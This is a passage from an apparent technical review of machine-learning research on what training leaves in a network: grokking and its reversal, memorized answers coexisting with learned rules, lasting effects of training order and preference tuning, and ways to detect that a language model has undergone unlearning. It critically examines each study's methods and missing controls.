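Ungrokking, the return to memorization, looks like fresh learning and doesn't seem to need a remnant of earlier memorization. The networks probably had little memorization to return to, because they had started on the full set of pairs. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks given that much of the data learned the rule immediately. Varma and colleagues likewise describe their starting networks as containing only the rule.

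A remnant of the earlier memorization could still help a grokked network memorize a small subset faster. One test would be to train two networks on the same subset, one that had memorized before it grokked and one that had learned the rule at once, and compare how quickly they memorized it. Neither Varma and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues report such a comparison. Another test might use two copies of a single grokked network, training one on pairs it had once memorized and the other on pairs it had never trained on. If the first copy memorized its pairs faster, the speedup would be tied to those particular examples.

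The experiments do show a trace of earlier training, but it comes from having learned the rule. Networks that had previously learned the rule kept an accuracy of about 70% on new pairs with only 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. In related runs, networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights and trained on the same data. Some of this difference may reflect unfinished training, since Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the networks that started from random weights would have improved with more training.

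The random starting weights also leave a trace in the trained network's key frequencies. These frequencies differed across Nanda and colleagues' five runs, and according to Varma and colleagues they are typically the ones that were strongest at the start.

### Wrong answers as markers

When the training data is correct, memorizing the examples and applying the rule produce the same answers to them. To tell the two apart, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of all additions modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly every new pair right, so it had both memorized examples and learned the rule.

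They could tell which neurons did which. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the Fourier components of a neuron's weights, the *inverse participation ratio* is

Σ|*fᵢ*|⁴ / (Σ|*fᵢ*|²)².

It equals 1 if only one component is nonzero and 1/97 if all 97 are equally large. The neurons formed two groups, one with high values, as the rule requires, and one with low values.

Pruning confirmed the role of each group of neurons. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratios, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on new pairs and on the uncorrupted training pairs. When they started with the highest ratios, the network kept giving the memorized wrong answers but no longer applied the rule.

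With enough weight decay, the network removed the memorized answers without any pruning. It first reached high accuracy on both training and new pairs. Its training accuracy then fell from 100% to about 100(1 − ξ)%, where ξ is the share of corrupted answers (about 65% accuracy in this case). Accuracy fell because the network now gave the true answers to the corrupted examples, which counted as mistakes. Few neurons with low ratios remained, so in this network the weights changed along with the behaviour.

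Batch normalization rescales each neuron's activation and multiplies it by a learned number. Networks that used it also stopped giving the wrong answers, but in a different way. Their memorizing neurons remained, with smaller multipliers. This resembles the two-weight network at (2, 0), where a large weight survives because the next one cancels its effect. Turning the multipliers back up could test whether the wrong answers are still there.

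Too much weight decay removed the rule as well. At the strongest setting, the network learned to answer new pairs perfectly, then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero.

### A rule hidden by memorized answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made the task harder by corrupting up to 80% of the training answers. They trained networks on half of all additions modulo 113, so at the highest corruption level, about 5,100 of the roughly 6,400 training answers were wrong. The networks memorized the wrong answers and generalized badly, so someone who saw only their answers might have concluded that they had never found the rule.

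The weights did contain the rule. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights, kept that frequency in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and deleted the rest. Accuracy on new pairs became nearly perfect, even at 80% corruption. A network made from the deleted parts still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but did poorly on new pairs.

The filter assumes that the task involves waves, but it takes their *phases*, or starting positions, from the trained weights. A neuron can contribute to addition only if the phases of its two incoming waves add up to that of its outgoing wave. The trained weights already nearly satisfied this condition, which suggests that the filter did not introduce the rule itself.

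Liu and Lu ranked neurons by the inverse participation ratio and by a measure of strength that does not assume waves. Keeping the highest-ranked neurons improved accuracy on new pairs, but far less than filtering every neuron did. In these networks, a single neuron can contribute to the rule through one frequency and to the memorized answers through the others.

This limits Doshi and colleagues' picture of separate groups of neurons, because removing neurons that seem to memorize can leave a good deal of memorized material in the rest. Doshi and colleagues' main network squared the input to each neuron, whereas Liu and Lu mostly used ReLU, which passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Doshi and colleagues also corrupted fewer answers in the pruning experiment. Either difference could make the two kinds of neuron easier to separate.

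The filter also improved networks trained only on correct answers. This agrees with the 70% drop in loss in Nanda and colleagues' network but doesn't explain what the leftover is.

### When the rule collapses later

A network can also lose its ability to generalize even if no training data is removed. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Its accuracy on new pictures peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this *anti-grokking* and also report it in a transformer trained on modular addition. Chance accuracy for ten digits would be 10%, although they describe the collapse as a return to chance.

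Before grokking and after the collapse, the network did well on training images and much worse on new ones. Prakash and Martin looked for differences in the weights with WeightWatcher, a tool Martin wrote, which measures how strongly each layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. In trained networks, a few of these strengths are usually much larger than the rest. An exponent α describes how quickly strengths become rarer as they get larger, so a lower α means very large strengths are more common.

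The tool also shuffles the numbers in each weight matrix and compares the resulting strengths with those predicted for random numbers. A strength far above the prediction is called a *correlation trap*. Shuffling destroys any arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so a trap shows that the values are unusual. Prakash and Martin attribute traps to a large shift in the average weight.

| Digit network without weight decay | Before grokking | Peak accuracy | After the collapse |
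| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps in the second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The weights are therefore enough to tell the two stages apart, without any training or test data. The late memorization also appears to differ from the original. The input pattern to which the first layer responded most strongly was noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and a shape resembling an 8 after the collapse. If the network had returned to its original memorization, the pattern would probably have become noise again.

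The traps may be a sign of long training more than of collapse. The digit network trained with weight decay also had traps after ten million steps, two in the first layer and one in the second, but its accuracy on new pictures fell only slightly. Testing a network that trained equally long but never grokked would help separate the two explanations.

The exponent α is even less reliable as a general sign. It fell in the digit network but rose after the collapse in the modular-addition network. Prakash and Martin found unusually many layers with a low α in two open-weight OpenAI language models, and suggest that this may harm the models' performance. Since α can move in either direction when generalization collapses, the finding is weak evidence that those models have memorized too much.

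### Unlearning after grokking

If grokking separates memorized examples from general knowledge, removing chosen examples from a network's memory might be easier afterwards. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) tested this mainly on image classifiers. It compared two saved versions of each network, one from its best point before grokking and one from after grokking, by applying the same unlearning methods to both. For CIFAR-10, the forget set contained 15% or 50% of the pictures in two of the ten classes.

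After unlearning, grokked networks scored 6 to 8 points lower on the forget set and 10 to 20 points higher on retained pictures than networks that had not grokked. Their results also varied less between runs. Liang and Li found that the gradients from the forget set and the retain set pointed in less similar directions after grokking, so a step that damaged performance on one set did less damage to the other.

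The grokked networks had part of their advantage before any unlearning. In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, the grokked version already classified 80.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 73.7% for the earlier version. Grokking also took five to six times as much training.

A lower score on the forget set isn't always better. With the unlearning method SCRUB, a simpler network scored 25.1% on the forget set when unlearning started before grokking and 3.7% when it started afterwards. A control retrained without the forgotten pictures would still have 85% of each class to learn from, so it should recognize many of the missing ones, as Siddiqui and colleagues' control recognized typical airplanes. By that standard, the grokked network ended up further from the control than the network that hadn't grokked. Its answers changed more selectively, but this is no evidence that its weights kept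 less of the forgotten pictures. Testing that would require a relearning test with a control.

### From arithmetic to large models

The precise measurements require knowing the rule in advance. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to analyse one small network, and their two measures apply only to tasks like modular addition. No one can list the equivalent of the key frequencies for a language model's knowledge of biology, remove everything else, and see whether the model improves.

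Grokking also needs special conditions. Nanda and colleagues found no gap between training and test performance when they trained a network on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, but the network grokked when they limited it to 700 examples. Pretraining a language model on mostly new text is closer to the first case, though fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs is closer to the second.

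The efficiency account assumes only two possible solutions, an efficient one that generalizes and an inefficient one that memorizes. Varma and colleagues expect large models to contain many solutions with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Such a model might not have a single critical dataset size, and removing some of its training data could weaken different abilities at different dataset sizes.

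Some results differ even between small networks. Batch normalization stopped Doshi and colleagues' two-layer network from giving the wrong answers, but in the transformers and three-layer networks they also tested, it only helped the rule and the memorized answers coexist. Weight decay stopped the wrong answers in all of these networks, so its effect is more likely to carry over, if training lasts long enough.

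Liu and Lu's filter recovered the rule almost completely because they knew which pattern to look for, while a general ranking of neurons recovered only part of it from the same weights. So if a search finds no memorizing neurons in a larger language model, the memorized material may still be there, mixed into neurons that have other functions.

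## Networks trained in different orders that reach the same accuracy

When two networks learn from the same data in different orders, their final weights may still depend on the order. Comparing the networks directly would be misleading, because each will usually do better on the task it learned last.

### A shared final stage

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trains two copies of a small image network in different orders, then gives both the same final training. The copies start from identical weights. One learns the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9 for another ten, while the other learns the two halves in the opposite order. Both then train on 50,000 pictures of all ten digits, using the same batches in the same order.

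Mutlu counts a pair of networks as matched once both classify at least 97% of the test images correctly and their accuracies differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion within 10,000 steps of the common training, or about 26 passes through the training images.

Since equivalent networks can have very different weights, Mutlu compares activations instead, using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). For each network, the method takes one layer's activations for the same set of pictures and subtracts each neuron's average. It then multiplies the activations for picture *i* by those for picture *j*, neuron by neuron, and adds up the products. The result, *Kᵢⱼ*, is large if the layer responds to the two pictures in a similar way. If *L* is the same table for the other network,

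CKA = Σ*KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ*Kᵢⱼ*² · Σ*Lᵢⱼ*²).

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if their entries are uncorrelated. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons' activations. For example, if one neuron's activations for four pictures are 1, 1, −1 and −1 and the other's are 3, 1, −1 and −3, CKA is 0.8. Reversing the sign of every activation in one network doesn't change CKA.

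Mutlu's *history score* is 1 minus the CKA averaged over two layers (the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it), measured on 2,000 test images. A score of 0 means perfect agreement on this measure.

### What remained after the common training

The table includes a second version of the experiment, in which one task used all ten digits upright and the other used the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. The common training then used both orientations.

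| Networks compared | Pairs | Accuracy gap, in points | Predictions that differed | History score (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split digits, when first matched | 16 | At most 0.2 | 3.06% | 0.139 (0.127–0.153) |
| Split digits, 10,000 steps | 20 | 0.25 | 2.74% | 0.153 (0.144–0.164) |
| Split digits, 50,000 steps | 5 | 0.18 | 2.93% | 0.190 (0.161–0.219) |
| Rotated digits, when first matched | 5 | At most 0.2 | 3.17% | 0.162 (0.141–0.182) |
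| Rotated digits, 10,000 steps | 5 | 0.11 | 2.44% | 0.165 (0.154–0.178) |

The difference did not fade over 50,000 steps. In four of the five pairs it grew after step 10,000, but Mutlu does not claim a general increase from so few pairs. The effect also appeared with rotated digits, so it doesn't depend on each network learning half of the labels first.

The persistence is less surprising given how Mutlu trained the networks. Weight decay might have gradually removed the difference, but Mutlu didn't use it. After dozens of passes, the networks had also probably fitted nearly every training image, so the gradients would have been too small to change the weights much.

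The networks matched in accuracy but not in their individual answers. After 10,000 steps they were wrong on an average of 1.40% and 1.52% of the test pictures, so they could disagree on at most 2.92%. They disagreed on 2.74%, so they almost never got the same picture wrong. This is odd, because some handwritten digits are hard for any network. The disagreement figure may cover a different set of test pictures from the accuracy figures. Either way, an examiner could have told the two networks apart by comparing their answers picture by picture, without looking inside them, so the experiment is weak evidence for a trace that outputs do not show.

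### Probes and leaky neurons

To test whether one network had learned less, Mutlu froze each pair at 10,000 steps and trained new linear classifiers on the activations of the fully connected layer. With 500 labelled pictures per digit, the classifiers for the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.24). With 50 per digit, the classifiers for the network that had started with 0 to 4 were more accurate by 0.58 points (0.07 to 1.09). The intervals for 25 and 100 pictures both included zero. The two layers therefore contain nearly the same information about the digits, although the layer from the network that started with 0 to 4 may make it slightly easier to learn from a few examples.

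Another control replaced the networks' ReLU activations with LeakyReLU to test a possible cause. If a neuron's input is negative for every picture, ReLU passes back no gradient, so the neuron's incoming weights stop changing and could preserve something from an earlier task. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so such a neuron can keep learning. After 50,000 steps, the average score was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, a difference of 0.040 (0.018 to 0.077).

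The difference had the same sign in all five pairs, but it was not significant at the usual threshold in either of two standard tests (*p* = 0.097 and 0.0625). The second value is the lowest that test can give with five pairs. The ReLU networks in this comparison also had an average accuracy gap of 0.58 points, so many of them were probably not matched by Mutlu's own criterion. The comparison used a learning rate of 0.04 instead of 0.05 because LeakyReLU was unstable at the higher rate. The ReLU score at 50,000 steps was 0.190 at the higher rate and 0.155 at the lower one, a difference nearly as large as the one seen when the neuron type changed.

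### Would any small disturbance do the same?

A history score would likely be above zero even if the order of the tasks had no special effect. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained image networks repeatedly while varying one source of randomness at a time. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test pictures when they differed only in their random starting weights, and on 10.6% when they differed only in how the data was shuffled. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent also led to 10.6% disagreement. CKA varied little between the sources of randomness they compared. Starting from identical weights, as Mutlu's pairs did, therefore does not prevent large differences later.

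*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives another reason to use a baseline. The experimenters had to delete almost all the principal components of a network's activations before CKA registered a larger difference than it did between networks with different random seeds. CKA does detect real structure, since in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) each layer's closest match in a separately trained network was the corresponding layer. But a score of 0.139 is hard to interpret without the score for two networks with the same history.

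Mutlu reports no control in which both networks learn the tasks in the same order, with the batches shuffled differently, before the common training. If such pairs also scored about 0.14, the order of the tasks would not explain that score.

The predictions are weak evidence that order did matter. Summers and Dinneen also trained small networks on handwritten digits. Their pairs disagreed on 0.56% of pictures when every source of randomness varied, and on 0.30% after the one-bit change. Mutlu's pairs disagreed about five times as often as the 0.56% figure. However, Summers and Dinneen's networks were more accurate (99.14%) and were trained differently, so this comparison cannot replace a control.

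The study is also a single-author preprint covering one dataset and one small architecture, as its limitations section partly acknowledges. It provides good evidence that differences between networks can outlast long shared training, but it does not show that those differences can be attributed to a particular training history. The history score is the same whichever network comes first in the formula, so even with a proper baseline, an examiner could not use it to determine which of the two had started with the low digits.

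### What the order itself leaves

Training order does not always leave a trace in the weights. If the two-weight network starts at (*a*, *b*) = (1, 1) and learns, in very small steps, *y* = 2*x* and then *y* = *x* again, its weights move to about (1.41, 1.41) and return to exactly (1, 1), because *a*² − *b*² stays constant.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found the same in a simple linear recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself. Ten numbers describe how the network learns, but only four affect its outputs. When they trained it on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values. Adding random noise to the training targets broke the conservation law that made them return, and the six numbers that don't affect the outputs drifted while the outputs stayed nearly the same. They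 report that nonlinear networks retain their history more readily.

Where order does leave something, its direction can be calculated. Suppose a linear network at (0, 0) takes one step on task A, outputting 2 for the input (1, 1), and one on task B, outputting 0 for (1, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, the weights end at (0.18, 0.2). If B comes first, they end at (0.2, 0.2), because the network already gives the right answer for B and the first step changes nothing. In general, for a small learning rate η, the difference is approximately

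η²(*H_B g_A* − *H_A g_B*),

where *g* is the gradient of each task at the starting weights and *H* describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. In the example this gives (−0.02, 0), which is exactly the difference between the two results.

In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) used this formula to identify the training order in four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair of data sources, Sweeney trained two copies of a model for one step on each source, in opposite orders, and checked whether the difference between their weights pointed in the predicted direction or the opposite one. This correctly identified each copy's order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

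Unlike the history score, this trace is attributable, but finding it requires the starting model, both finished models and the two data sources. The part of the weight difference along the predicted direction also shrinks with further training, so one step on each source is a much easier case than Mutlu's thousands of steps of common training.

### When a model learned a name

Training order can also show up within a single model, as a difference between what it learned early and what it learned late. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up alias so the model could not recognize anyone from pretraining. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, for five epochs each.

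They then asked the model what each alias meant, in wording it had not seen during fine-tuning, and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages, when projected onto a suitable plane, lay on a nearly straight line in training order. One axis of that plane was the average difference between the first and last groups, which guarantees that those two are separated but does not determine the order of the four in between. An axis based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put the first four in the right order. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs, with different aliases, were roughly parallel.

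A linear probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. When the model learned all the groups mixed together from the start, accuracy was 50%, as expected if the order causes the effect.

The probe might be detecting how familiar an alias is to the model, and training order might matter only because it affects familiarity. Several results fit this explanation. The direction that separates aliases the model has seen from those it has never seen also puts the six groups in training order. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five moved that group further towards the recent end, and retraining on an old group moved it all the way to that end.

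To test simpler explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected aliases from an early and a late group so that the two sets matched on six properties of the activations, such as their overall size. They did the same for seven properties of the outputs, such as the model's uncertainty about the next word. Probes trained on the matched sets did about as well as probes trained on the same number of random examples, except at two of the last ten token positions. Matching on the variety and uncertainty of the text the model then generated lowered accuracy by several points at most positions.

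The online post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests a related explanation. A simple formula can use the activations in a language model's later layers to estimate how well the model predicted a word. If the model predicts recently learned data better, the probe might be detecting that difference. None of the 13 properties measures whether the model's predictions are right. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues also matched the examples on several measures of the preceding text, including how probable the model had found it, and the matching made almost no difference at most token positions.

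Further training is a better test. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together, which should have made the groups about equally familiar and equally well predicted. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63% and then stayed mostly level. In a version with more natural aliases and wording, it fell from about 80% to 60%. In both cases, about a third of the probe's original advantage over guessing remained. As in Mutlu's experiment, the training used no weight decay.

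The signal is tied more to the alias than to individual training examples. In a variant where every alias appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

Using the probe requires activations and some aliases whose stage is already known. The parallel lines suggest that a direction found in one model might work in another, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not show that the method can date material from pretraining. (Other work, which Potts (2026) describes in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, relates pretraining order to the probabilities a model gives to its training text.)

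### Detours in preference tuning

Sometimes training history is visible in behaviour without any special measurement. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is the method from which NPO derives, and it uses both the preferred and the rejected answer. Its loss for a pair is

log(1 + e^(−β*m*)),

where *m* is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and β is a setting the developer chooses.

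In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral 7B in two ways that ended with the same β. One run used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps, then 0.01 for another 200. The scores below, averaged over five random seeds, compare the length-adjusted log-probabilities of right and wrong answers. A positive score means the right answer has the higher adjusted log-probability.

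| Ability | Direct | With detour | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this *hysteresis*, a physics term for a state that depends on how it was reached, and argues that too much pressure from preference training does lasting damage. But the version with the detour also trained for twice as many steps. Pollanen assumes the extra training should have helped, yet more preference training can itself weaken other abilities. Without a version trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, we can't tell whether the detour or the extra training caused the damage.

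The detour may also not have been a stronger setting. For β*m* to equal 1, *m* has to reach 100 at β = 0.01 but only 50 at β = 0.02, so a higher β can let the loss fall with less movement away from the original model. The measurements also used only three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims. In the main series of experiments, a single run at β = 0.01 scored +0.04 on logic and +1.25 on resisting false claims, far from the averages in the table.

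Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) controlled for the amount of training in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of either web text or text about safety, then gave both versions the same instruction training. The two versions scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. After identical DPO, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 points in the safety version. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

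To test the effect of order separately, they trained two more versions on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many points refusal on three sets of harmful requests fell during DPO.

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety text last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text first | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

These are large differences for two models trained on the same text. The results are averages over three seeds, but the seeds varied the instruction training, DPO and evaluation, and the paper does not describe repeating the pretraining. It therefore lacks a control that Mutlu's study also needs, a measure of how much two models with the same training history would differ. The closest substitute is the version trained only on the filtered web text, which retained its refusals no better than the ordinary web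 version.

The safety text also had little effect when it made up a tiny share of training. In a model already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusals by only about 0.5 points. In the main experiment, the safety version also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better sense of what to refuse.

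*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern with knowledge of music. Some models saw part of the music data early in training and others did not. The two groups performed about the same after the main music training but differed substantially after further fine-tuning on other material.

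## Detecting that a model has been unlearned

Unlearning pushes a model in a consistent direction, so it may leave a clearer trace than the order of training does. Auditors could use that trace to check whether a developer applied unlearning, though attackers could also use it to choose which models to target with relearning attacks.

### Recognizing an unlearned model from its answers

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* studied four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers removed hazardous knowledge from one copy of each model with RMU, which scrambles activations, and from another with NPO, which makes unwanted text unlikely. They then asked the original and an unlearned copy the same questions, and trained a small classifier to tell which had produced each answer. One version of the classifier used only the text, and another used the final-layer activations, from which the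 model calculates its scores for the next token.

The training data came from 2,900 questions on hazardous topics and 2,900 from the MMLU exam. The tests used 355 new questions from each of these sources and 355 from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly for RMU, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Text, hazardous topics | Text, MMLU | Text, UltraChat | Activations, lowest of the three |
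| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 98.3 |
| Yi 34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 99.9 |

The high scores on hazardous topics are unsurprising because RMU models often answer such questions with gibberish. Their answers to ordinary questions read normally. The classifier could barely distinguish the two Zephyr models on these questions using text alone, but it hardly ever failed when it used activations.

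Both versions of the classifier detected NPO with more than 98% accuracy for every model and every kind of question. But NPO had also damaged the models. Yi's MMLU score fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, and it answered a harmless multiple-choice question with a string of placeholder tokens that users never normally see. This damage is obvious without a classifier. RMU lowered Yi's MMLU score by less than two points, so the classifier's 95.8% accuracy at detecting RMU on MMLU is more impressive.

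The paper concludes that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Four models from different families are weak evidence for this, particularly as Qwen was slightly harder to classify than the smaller Llama on ordinary questions. The RMU settings also differed between models, with a target length of 6.5 for Zephyr and 460 for Qwen.

These figures are for single answers, but an examiner can ask many questions. If a classifier is right 65% of the time, and its errors on different questions are independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 questions is right more than 99.9% of the time. Asking the same question repeatedly helps much less. For Llama on MMLU, the experimenters generated three answers to each question and counted a success if the classifier classified at least one correctly. If the errors had been independent, the score would have risen from 78.9%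 to about 99%, but it rose only to 82.5%, apparently because only some questions elicit answers that distinguish the models.

The text classifier's accuracy also depends on its training questions. When the experimenters trained it only on answers about hazardous topics, its accuracy for Yi on MMLU dropped to 61.4%, so the difference in ordinary answers is evidently not a weaker form of the gibberish.

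### Where the activations shift

To find out what the classifiers might be using, the experimenters looked for *spectral fingerprints*, which are shifts in activations along their directions of greatest variation. They collected activations from the original and unlearned models' answers to 3,000 MMLU questions, centred them, and calculated the leading right singular vector, which gives the direction of the first principal component. Projecting an activation onto this direction reduces thousands of numbers to one. If the two models produce clearly different distributions of that number, the fingerprint is visible on a simple graph.

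The leading direction, along which pooled activations vary most, reveals only a large shift between models. Suppose an examiner pools equal numbers of activations from two models, and each model's activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another. A shift of size *s* between the models adds *s*²/4 to the pooled variance along the direction of the shift. A shift of 2 along the second direction raises its variance to 2, so the first direction still leads, and projecting onto it shows no difference between the models. A shift of 4 raises the variance to 5, so the second direction leads.

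NPO models had a strong fingerprint in the final layer. This fits how NPO works, since it trains the outputs directly and can change any layer to do so.

With RMU, the final layer showed no visible shift along the leading direction. The shifts appeared in the middle layers because RMU had edited only those layers. They were the fifth to seventh in Zephyr and Llama, the eighth to tenth in Qwen, and the thirteenth to fifteenth in Yi. The shifts were faint in Zephyr and clearest in Yi, and the text classifier was also less accurate for Zephyr than for Yi. RMU's penalty for changing activations on retained text keeps the shift on ordinary questions small. The later layers, which still have their original weights, mix the shift with everything else they compute.

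The near-perfect classifiers show that the final layer still carries the difference in a less simple form. The paper also plots the two models' activations using supervised UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and the activations separate cleanly. These plots are much weaker evidence than the classifiers' accuracy on new questions, because supervised UMAP uses the correct labels to arrange the points.

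The experimenters looked for RMU's fingerprints in layers they knew it had edited, so the results don't show that an outsider could locate an edit. An outsider who had the original model could find the changed layers without fingerprints, by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Some edits can also be recognized from the form of this difference. Removing a single direction *u* from a weight matrix *W* changes it by −*uuᵀW*. Apart from rounding, this difference has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

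### Unlearned or merely altered

All these classifiers learned to distinguish an unlearned model from its own original. They could do this accurately by responding to damage or to any recent change in the weights, rather than to unlearning specifically.

No experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* includes a never-trained control or a model fine-tuned for another purpose. In one experiment, a single text classifier learned to distinguish eight models, four originals and their RMU versions, and did so well on hazardous topics. Because it could also tell the originals apart, the method evidently detects whatever makes a model recognizable. Fine-tuning on recipes or legal documents might make a model recognizable too, which is a reason to include these controls.

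The best evidence for a trace specific to unlearning comes from testing classifiers on a model they were not trained on. The table shows the accuracy of activation classifiers trained on one RMU model and its original, then tested on another pair, with equal numbers of hazardous and ordinary questions.

| Trained on | Tested on Zephyr | Tested on Llama | Tested on Qwen | Tested on Yi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
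| Zephyr | 99.9% | 75.0% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama | 58.0% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Yi | 94.2% | 75.3% | 95.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy when classifiers are transferred between models ranges from about 49%, no better than guessing, to over 99%. The paper's text gives a range of 82% to nearly 100% for the three classifiers that transfer well, but two of them scored only about 75% on Llama. A classifier would also score 75% if it recognized only the disrupted answers on hazardous topics and guessed on the rest.

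The scores above 90% can't be explained in this way, so these classifiers must have detected something that RMU does to several models even on ordinary questions. It is hard to say what, because different models' neurons do not correspond to each other, and the experimenters had to compress some activations or pad them with zeros to make them the same length. A classifier that still works after this may depend on something as crude as the overall size of the activations, which other kinds of fine-tuning could also change.

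A useful control would be to apply RMU to a subject the model had never learned, such as a set of invented facts, so that the procedure had nothing to remove. If the classifier still flagged the model, it would be detecting the procedure itself. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless text for the same number of steps would test whether the classifier flags every altered model. Asking more questions would not correct that kind of error.

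The most important missing comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. Even perfect unlearning would produce a model that differs from the original, so a classifier of this kind could flag it. Certified unlearning limits how well a detector can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one, which these accuracies don't measure. O'Brien and colleagues' models would suit a first comparison, since some were pretrained on filtered text and others were treated after training.

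For now, a positive result is good evidence that a model differs from a known original in a way typical of RMU or NPO. It doesn't show that the model has lost any knowledge, or whether lost knowledge could return.

### Finding the removed subject

The same paper also covers *forget-data detection*, which tries to tell whether a question belongs to the subject a model has unlearned. It uses four properties of the model's next-token probabilities: their entropy (high when the model is uncertain), the highest single probability, the combined probability of the few most likely tokens, and the divergence from the original model's probabilities.

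RMU and NPO shift the entropy of a model's output in opposite directions. On hazardous questions, RMU raised Llama's entropy from 4.4 to 7.3, while NPO lowered it almost to zero because the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. On MMLU questions, RMU made little difference (5.6 to 5.8), but NPO still lowered it to 1.3.

The experimenters used the NPO version of Zephyr to define typical values for questions inside and outside the removed subject, then compared the other unlearned models with those values. Accuracy was above 70% on an even mix of the two kinds of questions, and highest for NPO. RMU models also passed 70%, which is surprising because their entropy moves the other way.

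Some of the supporting figures look wrong. A model's divergence from itself should be zero, but the paper lists 0.35 for the original Llama on hazardous questions. Qwen's values after NPO are all identical to the original model's, although NPO considerably lowered its accuracy on the hazardous questions. The 70% figure therefore needs independent confirmation.

If it holds up, this method comes closer than the classifiers to identifying what someone removed. But it can only confirm a suspicion, because an examiner must first think of the subject and have questions about it. A positive result identifies the subject but doesn't recover any of the answers.

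### Measuring what is left

A different kind of test starts from a known forget set and estimates how much information about it remains. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) did this with TOFU's fictitious authors and included a control retrained without the forget set.

Linear probes were trained to tell from a model's final-layer activations whether a question belonged to the forget set. If half the questions are in the forget set, a perfect probe extracts 1 bit per question and a useless one extracts none. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.66 extracts 1 + log₂ 0.66, or about 0.4 bits.

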